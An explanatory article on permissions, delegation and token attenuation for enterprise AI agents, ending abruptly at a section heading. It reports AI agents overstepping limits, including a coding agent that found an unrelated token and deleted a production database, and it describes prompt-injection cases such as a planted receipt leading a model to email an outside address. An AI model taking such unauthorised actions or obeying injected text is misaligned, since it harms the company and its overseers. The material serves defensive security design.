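# Governing communication and permissions among AI agents inside enterprises

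## What is an enterprise agent, and where does its authority come from?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function or service the program can call, such as a database query or a payment interface. Companies now run agents inside their own business systems, where the agents read mail, update records and hand work to one another. To do this, each agent needs permissions. A permission is a right to perform one kind of action on one kind of resource, such as reading purchase orders or creating payments. Governing a company's agents largely means deciding which permissions each one holds and what it may ask of the others, and keeping records that can later show who requested an action and who carried it out.

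Most of the ideas come from ordinary computer security, and some are fifty years old. These are harder to apply to agents because an agent resembles neither an employee nor a conventional program, the two actors that companies already know how to control. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, compares how all three would process the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices odd details, and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. Conventional software applies the same fixed rules each time and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related correspondence, choose among its tools, and carry on when information is missing.

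The difference shows when something unexpected happens. In OpenAI's example, a document-signing subscription that invoice processing depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognizes that renewing it is a new commitment and escalates. The software stops because no rule covers renewals. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription helps with its task and try to pay. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorized it to commit the company to a contract.

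Unneeded permissions are riskier in an agent than in a conventional program. A conventional program will mostly leave them unused because its code doesn't invoke them, but an agent chooses its actions as it runs and may find a use for any of them.

### Three agents and one invoice

In a hypothetical company, an employee on the facilities team receives a $4,800 invoice from a cleaning contractor and tells an assistant agent to handle it. The assistant agent asks a procurement agent to process the invoice. The procurement agent checks the invoice and asks a payments agent to pay it.

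| Agent | May read | May change | May ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agent | The employee's mail, calendar and files | The employee's files; mail sent in the employee's name | The procurement agent, to process an invoice |
| Procurement agent | Purchase orders, contracts, delivery and supplier records | The status of an invoice: matched, disputed or approved | The payments agent, to pay an approved invoice |
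| Payments agent | Approved invoices, suppliers' bank details | The payments ledger; the company's bank account, by payments of up to $10,000 to registered suppliers | No other agent |

Neither the employee nor the assistant agent has permission to make payments, but a request typed to the assistant agent can still lead to a payment from the company's account. The sequence from the employee through each agent that acts on the request is called a delegation chain. An agent's effective reach is everything it can cause to happen, directly or by asking other agents. The assistant agent's effective reach therefore includes payments, even though its row in the table contains no payment permission.

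### Identity, authentication and authorization

Suppose the payments agent instructs the bank's interface to pay the contractor. Identity is who is acting, here the payments agent. Authentication is the proof of that identity, typically a secret key or other credential that only this agent should hold. Authorization is what the agent may do, here pay registered suppliers up to $10,000. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, treats identity, authentication, authorization, delegation and logging as separate problems.

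Every check can pass on a payment that should never have happened. If the contractor's invoice is a forgery that the procurement agent failed to catch, the payments agent's identity and credential are still genuine, and $4,800 is still under the limit. These checks don't establish whether the payment properly follows from a request made by a person with the right to make it. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, whose author is developing a protocol for this purpose, argues that most company systems cannot yet determine this.

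### Whose authority an agent uses

An agent can get its authority from a user's login, a service account that several programs share, or an identity of its own. The choice affects what the agent can do and what an investigator will find in the audit record, the log of who did what and when.

The simplest arrangement is for the assistant agent to work under the employee's login, opening the mailbox and sending mail as the employee. The agent then has no direct permissions that the employee lacks. Those permissions may still be broad, since an employee's account often opens shared folders, personnel pages and expense tools that have nothing to do with a cleaning invoice. The log is also ambiguous, because a message to the contractor confirming new bank details appears under the employee's name whether the employee or the agent sent it. OpenAI advises companies not to treat an agent's identity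 as interchangeable with a worker's, and Booth and colleagues want access systems to be able to tell the two apart.

A service account belongs to software instead of a person. The company might run both the procurement agent and the payments agent under one service account, "finance-automation", to save some administration. But the account must hold every permission that either agent needs, so the procurement agent can now create payments without asking anybody, and the division of labor in the table no longer limits what either agent can do. Sharing an account also makes the log less useful because, according to the O'Reilly piece, when three agents share an account, all their actions look alike.

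The problem is older than agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* used the word "principal" for whatever a computer system grants authorizations to, and called it the "unit of accountability". It called a principal that several individuals may use a "protection group". A shared service account is a protection group whose members are programs, so its log can attribute actions only to the group. Sharing also raises the risk of theft. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, lists shared, unchanging and poorly protected keys among those that attackers can steal.

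The same guidance recommends making each agent a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. Log entries then identify the payments agent, and the company can suspend that agent without stopping the others. But an entry reading "payments agent paid $4,800" still leaves out the procurement agent and the employee. OpenAI asks for evidence that connects the person who started the work to the agent, the task, the action and its effect, and an agent's identity is only one part of that evidence.

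It also removes the limit that the employee's login placed on an agent's authority. In the invoice example, suppose the assistant agent works under the employee's login and the other two agents have their own identities. The payments agent then holds authority that the employee never had, which makes it useful but also means that a request to it can be dangerous.

### Tokens, scopes and standing access

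Agents commonly show their authority with a token, a digital credential that specifies what its holder may do, and often for how long and where. The individual rights in a token are called scopes. A token for the procurement agent might have one scope for reading invoices and another for changing their status, but none for payments. Many systems issue tokens under OAuth, a standard for generating, protecting and delivering them. OpenID Connect extends OAuth to cover authentication. An older and cruder credential is the static API key, a fixed string that gives whoever presents it access to a service and contains no information about who they are.

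OpenAI recommends against giving agents shared or long-lived credentials. In the arrangement it describes, an employee's request creates a task, and the task gets a token bound to both the agent and the employee. The agent's software exchanges that token for narrower, short-lived ones, each good for a specific resource and action. How this narrowing works along a whole chain depends on token formats and on rules that differ between systems.

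Standing access is permission that persists between tasks until someone removes it, unlike access granted for one task. A short token lifetime does not by itself prevent standing access. If the payments agent's token expires after fifteen minutes but the agent can get another at any hour, even when no invoice is waiting, it still has standing access to the company's bank account.

### The protocols that connect agents

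The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for agents to reach tools. An AI application, called the host, runs one or more clients, each connected to exactly one server. The server offers tools, data and prompt templates. In the invoice example, the bank's interface could be reached through an MCP server that offers a tool for creating payments. The payments agent's client would send a request naming that tool, the contractor and the amount. The host controls which connections exist and handles the user's consent. The protocol's versioning page gives 2026-07-28 as the current version, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next. In the current version, requests don't depend on a continuing session. Requests sent over the web also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway between agent and server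 can allow or refuse them without parsing their contents, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and enterprise-ready security among the priorities for coming releases.

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol covers requests from one agent to another. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists 1.0.0 as the latest released version and describes an open standard for communication between independent, "potentially opaque" agent systems. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced in August that the standard was moving to the Agentic AI Foundation. According to the foundation, the protocol standardizes four objects. The procurement agent would publish an Agent Card, which states what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The assistant agent would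 send it a Message containing the invoice. The work becomes a Task, with an identifier and a state, and whatever the task produces, perhaps a confirmation of payment, is an Artifact. "Opaque" means that the assistant agent can see the card and the progress of the task, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The procurement agent can therefore use a payments agent without disclosing that to the assistant agent. This makes it easier to connect agents from different vendors, but harder to see from one end of a chain what a request set off at the other.

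### The confused deputy

A program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks that authority is a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's engineers gave a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep statistics on its own use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

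The compiler held authority from two sources, its own license and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which to use for which file. Hardy found no bug in the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct until the engineers added the license. Checking file names would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Hardy's solution was to have the user hand over a reference that both identifies the output file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would then write the user's output on the user's authority alone.

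The payments agent is in the compiler's position because it can pay, the employee cannot, and the request it receives started with the employee. Agents are also easier to confuse than compilers. The Tymshare user had to know a particular file name, whereas text in an email or a supplier's document can influence what an agent decides to do. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust whatever it sends them. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The attack takes longer to detect because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

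### Least privilege

The standard defense is least privilege, the rule that an actor should hold only the permissions its task needs, and only while the task needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

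Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it doesn't stop the deputy from being tricked into misusing the permissions it still has. In Hardy's story, permission to write only the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have ruined the statistics file by naming it as the output file. Similarly, the payments agent's limits stop it from emptying the company's account, but it can still pay a forged invoice for $4,800 in a registered supplier's name.

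Agents also make least privilege harder to apply. For a conventional program, an engineer can in principle read the code and list the permissions it needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and they leave the question to readers of their draft. In practice someone has to guess, and if they guess too generously, the agent has excess permissions, meaning permissions it has been granted but does not need for its work. The excess can grow over time, which is called permission drift.

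Companies look for excess permissions through access reviews, which are recorded checks in which a responsible person confirms, reduces or removes an actor's permissions. An agent's owner, the named person accountable for the agent and its access, is the natural person to answer the reviewer's questions.

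## Why do agents end up with more access than their work needs?

An agent's excess permissions are those a company has granted it but its work doesn't need. An agent can end up with them without being granted anything new, because its work can change. Suppose the procurement agent goes live with six permissions: reading purchase orders, contracts, delivery records and supplier records, changing an invoice's status, and asking the payments agent to pay. At first, its work needs all six. Six months later, the legal department takes over checking invoices against contracts. The agent can still read every supplier contract, though its work no longer requires it.

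Permission drift can therefore happen when G, the set of permissions an agent has been granted, grows or when N, the set its work needs, shrinks. Growth in G is easier to notice because someone has to make the grant, whereas nothing changes in the access system when N shrinks.

The answer also depends on the period over which one measures need. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates excess at every step of a task. For example, a job might have three steps that each need one permission: reading the purchase order, changing the invoice's status and asking for payment. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, for a total of six. If it gets each permission on first use and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires when its step ends, the total is zero. Every action the job requires succeeds in all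 three arrangements, so checking whether each action was allowed would give the same result for all three.

N may not have a single smallest version either. Suppose the procurement agent must look up a supplier's address, and the system offers one permission to read everything about suppliers and another to read and edit only their addresses. Either would work, but each allows something the other does not, so it isn't obvious which is "least". *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in published permission catalogues, where the usual rule that a broader scope includes the narrower ones doesn't settle every comparison.

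A permission that an agent needs can also allow more than its work requires, and counting permissions doesn't reveal this excess. The payments agent may pay up to $10,000, but if no legitimate invoice exceeds $6,000, the rest of the limit is excess. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to the choice of tools, the details of each action, such as its recipient and amount, and the amount of data returned to the model.

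### Effective reach

An agent's permissions, G, cover only what it may do itself, so its effective reach can grow while G stays the same. If the company raises the payments agent's limit to $50,000, a request typed to the assistant agent and passed on to the payments agent can lead to a $50,000 payment. Someone checking the assistant agent's permissions would find no change.

Permissions can also combine so that agents can do together what none of them can do alone. Suppose the company adds a supplier agent, which registers new suppliers when the procurement agent asks. The payments agent still pays only registered suppliers, and the supplier agent cannot pay anyone. But a forged invoice from an unknown firm could now lead the supplier agent to register the firm and the payments agent to pay it, so together the agents can pay almost anybody. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats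 how permissions might combine across agents, departments and security domains as a question for the design stage, before any agent runs.

Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks and found that some could pass a task to another agent, which ran under its own credentials (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*).

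Adding up all the agents' permissions can overstate what they can actually do, since the procurement agent should refuse an invoice that matches no purchase order. The size of the overstatement depends on how reliably the agents refuse such requests.

### How the excess builds up

Agents have much of their excess access from the start. A developer building the procurement agent doesn't yet know which records it will consult, and every missing permission interrupts a test. The quick solution is to give the agent access to the whole finance system and narrow that access later. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* connects this temptation to the flexibility that makes agents valuable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give two examples of overly broad design: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking,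 and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Developers often don't go back to narrow the access. Oso, which sells authorization software, lists administrator keys left over from early testing as a common pattern.

Sometimes the service offers no narrower permission. In *OAuthHub*, Li, Tian and Jin (2026) installed 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and found that 50 of them (81%) requested more data than their descriptions implied they needed. For example, a travel app that only needs flight confirmations has to request access to all of a user's email because Gmail's interface has no narrower permission that fits. These were ordinary apps, but an agent that connects to the same services faces the same choices.

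An agent working under an employee's login gets all of that employee's permissions, including those its task doesn't need. Employees have this extra access because companies grant permissions by role, and a role covers everything its holders might occasionally do. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains this as a practical compromise, since nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. An agent searching for a way to finish its task may well discover the extra access, which most employees never do. An agent using a shared service account similarly gets more access than its work needs.

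Connectors, the software that links an agent to an outside service, can gain new capabilities after the company has approved them. Suppose the procurement agent's connector to the supplier database offers only search and read, and an update adds a tool for editing bank details. If the agent's token already includes write permission, the new tool works at once without further approval. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, found that ChatGPT's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar requested this kind of excess access, including permission to modify and delete items, while the interface advertised only reading. If the token lacks write permission, the connector has to request it, and a busy user may simply agree. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, describes tool servers that request more permissions for each new feature and keep them all when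 features are removed.

Add-ons can also lead agents to use existing permissions that would otherwise go unused. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a procedure. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) analyzed 68,312 publicly available skills and found that 6,590, nearly 10%, took actions beyond what the user's request allowed or required. One skill for charting a week of focused work also included instructions to collect the computer's command history and send the report to an outside Telegram account. The study measured the skills' actions rather than the permissions agents had been granted, but an agent could collect the command history only if it had access to it.

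Temporary exceptions tend to become permanent. Suppose the payments agent breaks down on the last day of the quarter, and the finance director lets the procurement agent create payments directly until it is fixed. The repair takes a day, but the procurement agent keeps the permission for years. People complain about missing permissions but not about unneeded ones. Removing a permission also takes work. According to Oso, someone has to define the boundary, write the policy, and accept that it will sometimes block the agent.

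Tokens often remain valid after the task they were issued for is finished. Li and colleagues found that most OAuth providers end an app's access only after six months without use, and a few never do. With these providers, an agent that runs once a week would keep its access indefinitely. Static keys are also common. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 2,312 of 7,973 live servers, or 29%, relied on static tokens or API keys. Software can also let an agent keep access too long by checking its permissions once at startup and reusing the answer. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision.

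Yu and colleagues tested what leftover access makes possible. They gave a small language model, Qwen2 7B, a simulated mail task with four steps: read, draft, send an approved message, and archive. After the agent sent the message, a planted delivery receipt contained a request to send a second one to an outside address. In all nine runs where the agent still had permission to send, it sent the second message. In the three runs where the permission had expired after the approved message, the second message did not go out, and the agent still finished the task. The experiment was tiny and covered one workflow, with each step's needs known in advance, but it shows that an expired permission can stop an attack even when the attack fools the model.

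Need shrinks most when a project ends and leaves behind an agent that nobody owns. N drops to zero, and everything in G becomes excess. Arrakis found that about 76% of the enabled agents it examined had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180, although they kept their credentials and connections. Its chief executive, quoted by Pogorelec, said that "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". Some of these agents may have been waiting for a quarterly job, but that is less likely to explain six months of inactivity. Dormant agents can still be a risk, since outsiders could start about a quarter of them by sending a web request whose origin the agent could not verify. Arrakis sells protection against these problems and studied its own customers, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general.

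Finally, a company can replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions and leave G untouched. A permission that was harmless under one model may not be harmless under the next. The assistant agent has always been able to read the employee's files and send mail, but with an older model it might have done little more than draft replies. A newer one might find a supplier's changed bank details in a scanned letter and forward them to the procurement agent without being asked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of capabilities that designers did not anticipate and of agents combining tools in unexpected sequences. Models also differ in how readily they use excess access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one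 would have sufficed.

### The agencies' procurement scenario

A hypothetical case in the May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners shows several of these causes together. An organization gives its procurement agent broad access to reduce friction and evaluates the agent's permissions only at deployment. An attacker then misuses the trusted agent through a compromised tool, which the guidance describes as low-risk.

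Nobody in this story granted a permission after launch, but the procurement agent's effective reach grew because more agents acted on what it sent them. The tool's label was also misleading. The tool may have been low-risk when judged by its own function, but it fed an agent that could approve payments, so whoever controlled the tool could influence that agent. A single evaluation at deployment could have caught the broad grants but not the trust that developed later.

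### Three incidents

In real incidents, excess access usually occurs alongside stolen credentials or a model's mistake. These problems need different remedies, so they are worth separating.

Drift, a website chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. In Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how thieves used stolen tokens from about 8 August 2025 to export large volumes of data, which they then searched for more passwords and keys. According to a detailed timeline from the internet company Cloudflare (2025), one of hundreds of victims, the intruder logged in with Drift's credential on 12 August and listed every type of object in the company's Salesforce account. Five days later,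 the intruder exported the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text.

No model made a mistake here. But Cloudflare used the chatbot to let website visitors get in touch, which hardly seems to require counting users or exporting support cases in bulk. The thieves would have gained much less from a token that could only open new cases. By contrast, Google reports that the thieves also obtained tokens for Drift's email integration, but these opened only the mailboxes that users had connected to Drift.

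A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, according to founder Crane's April 2026 account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It mistakenly decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for a token, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but its hosting provider, Railway, also accepted it for deleting volumes. That volume also held the backups. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about details that came from the chatbot and adds that the data was eventually recovered.

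Nobody had asked for a deletion, so the decision was the model's error, but the token's excess permissions allowed that error to destroy data. PocketOS could not easily have avoided those permissions, because Railway's narrowest token could still do anything within one environment, according to The Daily WTF, a site about software failures. PocketOS could, however, have stored the token where the agent couldn't read it. In effect, the agent had the permissions of every credential it could find, including a token that had sat unused in a file and could delete the database.

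In the third case, a December 2025 interruption to Cost Explorer, the Amazon service that shows cloud customers what they are spending, the parties disagree about the cause. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate an environment, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". The Financial Times's sources also pointed to permissions. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, they said the AI tools had the same permissions as human workers, but the tools' output did not get the usual approval.

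Both sides therefore accept that the access was too broad, but they differ on whether the agent's decision was a separate failure. If the Financial Times is right, it probably was, because although a narrower role would have blocked the deletion, an engineer working by hand might never have attempted it.

### How large is the excess?

Zhu and colleagues measured agents' excess access most directly, by studying the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in late 2025. For each connector, they collected the permissions it requested at setup and the actions it supported. They then calculated the smallest set of permissions that would cover all those actions, and counted how many of the service's operations the requested set and the smallest set each allowed.

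| Service | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, needed | Claude, requested | Claude, needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | not studied | not studied |

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than their full set of functions required. Claude's excess on Google Drive came from an optional permission to modify and delete files. The excess for a particular task is larger than the table shows, since a user who only wants to search for an email needs far fewer than 32 operations. The companies may have changed their connectors since then.

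Agents may inherit permissions from workers' accounts. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million users and 3.6 billion permissions, and finds that corporate workers used less than 4% of their permissions over 90 days. The report counts a permission as used if a worker exercised it even once, so someone who can read 500 sales records and opens one counts as having fully used that permission.

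Much of the unused access behind the 4% figure seems to belong to idle accounts, since Cyera, Oso's research partner, reports that typically only about 4 in 100 workers take any action at all. Users who do act exercise 17% of their permissions and leave 83% unused, according to SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance*. The 17% figure is more relevant to an agent working under an active employee's login.

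Some of the unused permissions may also still be needed. An accountant may need a permission only once a year, and a 90-day window would probably miss it. Both Oso and Cyera also have a commercial interest in alarming results. The data still supports the conclusion that an agent with a copy of an employee's access will usually have far more than one task requires. Neither this study nor the connector study followed the same permissions over time, so they measure excess access but not how fast permissions drift.

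### The case for leaving some slack

A company may have good reasons to accept some excess access. The strict alternative is to list an agent's permissions in advance, but Zhu and colleagues observe that such lists are rarely complete and often make the agent less useful. Wu and colleagues measured this loss of usefulness for skills. When they removed the actions they had identified as excessive, only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks still worked, because an action that was excessive for one request was necessary for another. When they made the same actions available only for requests that called for them, all 249 tasks worked, although this did not block every excessive action.

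Asking a person to approve each additional permission has drawbacks too. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, Zhu and colleagues' system needed confirmation for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. People who face that many prompts may start approving them without reading, and then the prompts no longer protect anything. According to Oso, companies that restrict their agents heavily end up with agents that are useless or stay in testing indefinitely. Employees who find the approved agent useless may set up their own, with a personal account and a key that the security team has never seen. Security writers call these shadow agents (Badlani and Bansal, *Shadow Agents, Standing Privileges, and the Governance Gap Between Deployment and Discovery*, 2026). A slightly over-permissioned agent that the company knows about may be safer than a shadow agent.

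*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* argues that companies no longer have to make this compromise. Because an agent's task arrives as text, software can work out which permissions the task needs when it assigns the work, and withhold other credentials so the agent cannot misuse them. This is promising, but inferring permissions from text is error-prone. Zhu and colleagues gave five models a finished plan for each task and asked them to choose the smallest sufficient set of permissions. For plans that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed on average 12% more operations than necessary, and the weakest model's, Qwen3-30B's, allowed 119% more. Current models may do better. An attacker could also word a task so that it appears to need more access than it does.

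How much extra access is reasonable depends on what the agent could do with it. If the procurement agent can read delivery records it does not usually need, the company risks little and avoids interruptions when an unusual invoice arrives. Unneeded permission to edit suppliers' bank details is riskier because one convincing forged email could lead the agent to redirect payments to a thief.

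## How can authority be narrowed as work passes from agent to agent?

The payments agent needs permission to pay any registered supplier up to $10,000, because invoices vary in size and come from different suppliers. But the cleaning invoice requires only one payment of $4,800 to one contractor. The company can leave the agent's general permission in place and send a narrower authority with each task.

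### Two common defaults

In a simpler and common arrangement, each agent forwards the token it received. The employee's token gives access to the employee's mail and files, so the procurement and payments agents can read them too, though neither needs to. Every service along the way then records the employee as the actor. The invoice would still go unpaid because the employee has no permission to pay it, which makes it tempting to add that permission to the employee's account.

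A forwarded token can also leak from more places. An attacker might find one in a log file or crash dump and use it to start a new transaction, perhaps for a larger amount, according to *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and other internet standards. The draft calls it an anti-pattern for tools to forward the tokens they receive.

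In the other arrangement, no token travels with the request, and each agent acts on its own permissions. When the procurement agent sends a message, the payments agent can pay up to $10,000 regardless of the invoice amount, and the bank's records don't mention the employee. The payments agent can therefore become a confused deputy.

### Each grant a subset of the one before

Attenuation means narrowing authority at each step of a delegation chain, so that it can shrink but never grow. Let T1 be the set of actions that the task's first token allows, T2 the set for the next token, and T3 the set for the one after that. The rule is

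T3 ⊆ T2 ⊆ T1,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". An action here includes its details, such as who gets the money, how much and when. Lowering a limit or bringing forward an expiry time therefore makes the set smaller, even if the list of permissions looks the same.

If authority can only shrink as work is passed along, the first grant must include every permission the last step needs. The employee cannot make payments, so that grant must come from someone who can authorize them. Suppose the finance department allows facilities staff to start a task called "supplier invoice" and configures the company's authorization server, the service that issues tokens, to attach a fixed grant to every such task. At 11:00, the employee starts one for the cleaning contractor.

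| Token | Holder | Allowed actions | Amount limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Assistant agent | Read the invoice; email the contractor; read the contractor's purchase orders and delivery records; change the invoice's status; pay the contractor | $10,000 | 17:00 |
| T2 | Procurement agent | Read the invoice; read the contractor's purchase orders and delivery records; change the invoice's status; pay the contractor | $4,800 | 13:00 |
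| T3 | Payments agent | Read the invoice; pay the contractor | $4,800 | 11:30 |

The assistant agent cannot pay, even though T1 includes payment, because each service allows only actions that are in both T and the agent's own permissions, G. The assistant agent's G contains no payment permission, so the agent can pass on the authority to pay but cannot use it. The payments agent's G allows payments of up to $10,000, and T3 lowers that limit to $4,800 for this task.

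Suppose that hidden text in a delivery record tricks the procurement agent into requesting a token to pay $9,000 to a different registered supplier. The authorization server compares the request with T2, finds a different supplier and a higher amount, and refuses. Without tokens, the payment would have gone through. But if the hidden text instead persuades the agent to approve $4,800 for cleaning that never took place, the payment passes every check.

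The subset rule doesn't limit the number of payments either. If T3 allows a payment of $4,800 at 11:10, it allows another at 11:11, since both are in the set. To prevent this, the company has to make the token single-use or keep a running total. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a related device, the transaction token, for requests that pass between the small programs inside a single service. It fixes the details of one transaction, including the amount, and nobody can use it for another.

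The server must also determine whether one grant contains another. This is easy for amounts and times. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that comparing permissions requires an ordering of scopes, which depends on the business. For example, someone has to decide whether permission to edit a supplier's record includes permission to read it. Some pairs, like the two permissions for looking up a supplier's address, have no order.

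### Why the spread of rights is hard to predict

Companies want to know in advance whether an agent could ever obtain the right to make payments. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no method can answer such questions for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each actor, a column for each actor or resource, and a set of rights in each cell. A system also has a fixed list of commands. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or removes actors and resources. For example, a command might let agent A give agent B the right to read a file if A owns it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

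Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that these commands can imitate any computer program. They represented the program as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each actor in the table represents one square of the tape, and the rights in its cells record the symbol there and the machine's current state. Creating an actor lengthens the tape. They arranged the commands so that the right in question leaks exactly when the program halts. Turing had already proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts, so no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system.

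Particular systems can still be easy to analyze. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman gave an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. If no command creates actors or resources, the number of possible tables is finite, and a computer could in principle check them all. But some agents start other agents, so companies can't always rely on that restriction.

With attenuation, a handover can't add rights. T2 is contained in T1, so any right missing from T1 is also missing from T2, and the same is true of T3 and every later token. The company can therefore tell whether a right can spread down a chain by checking only the first grant, however many agents the chain contains and even if some of them don't exist yet.

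The argument covers only authority that arrives through the chain, not an agent's own permissions or keys it comes across, like the token the coding agent found at PocketOS. It also treats each chain separately. Suppose the assistant agent holds two tokens from separate chains, one for reading a personnel file and another for emailing the contractor. Both chains obey the rule, but the agent can use the tokens together to email the contractor something from the file. The company would need to keep the two tasks apart, for example in separate sessions that share no memory.

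### What each standard adds

Several existing standards can supply parts of this arrangement. The IETF numbers its published documents as RFCs.

With OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), the procurement agent presents T2 to the authorization server and receives T3 for the next step. The new token can record the person and agents involved. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that develops identity software for agents, includes a sample token that names a person as the subject and lists two agents, one nested inside the other, as acting for that person. The sample also contains a task identifier, the permitted action, the service it affects and an expiry time. AGNTCY's software does not yet issue such tokens. Token Exchange allows each new token to carry less authority, but the authorization server's policy still has to refuse requests for more.

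RFC 8707 ties a token to a specific service. The agent names the service when it requests the token, and any other service should reject the token. If someone takes over the server that holds purchase orders, the bank's interface should reject the tokens that agents send to that server.

RFC 8705 and RFC 9449 tie a token to its holder. An ordinary "bearer" token works for anyone who presents it, as the theft of Drift's tokens showed. Under RFC 8705, the token works only with a certificate that the agent presents when it opens an encrypted connection. Under RFC 9449 (DPoP), the agent signs a proof for each request with a private key. In both cases, a thief who copies the token can't use it without the agent's private key. Kasselman and colleagues note that proxies and load balancers often end one encrypted connection and start another, which breaks the link to the original certificate. Proofs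 attached to the message survive this, but services must guard against replay.

These schemes depend on giving the right key to the right program. SPIFFE, a standard for doing this, gives each running program an identifier that looks like a web address. A SPIFFE system inspects the program and its environment, issues a short-lived credential, and replaces it automatically before it expires. Kasselman and colleagues require every agent to have exactly one identifier of this general kind. They also forbid giving the language model access to the agent's credentials, so that nobody can trick the model into revealing them.

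Macaroons are tokens that a holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. They use HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message and that nobody can practically run backwards. Let k be the issuer's secret key. The issuer computes

s0 = HMAC(k, token identifier).

The assistant agent adds a condition and computes

s1 = HMAC(s0, "at most $4,800").

The procurement agent adds another:

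s2 = HMAC(s1, "expires at 11:30").

The payments agent receives the identifier, both conditions and s2. It could add a third condition, but it can't remove the second because it can't recover s1 from s2. A service that knows k repeats the calculation and accepts the token only if the codes match and the conditions hold. Biscuit tokens apply the same idea with public-key signatures, so a service can check them without holding the issuer's secret. The disadvantage of narrowing tokens this way is that the issuer isn't involved in the handover, so it can't log it.

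### "Delegation Without Trust"

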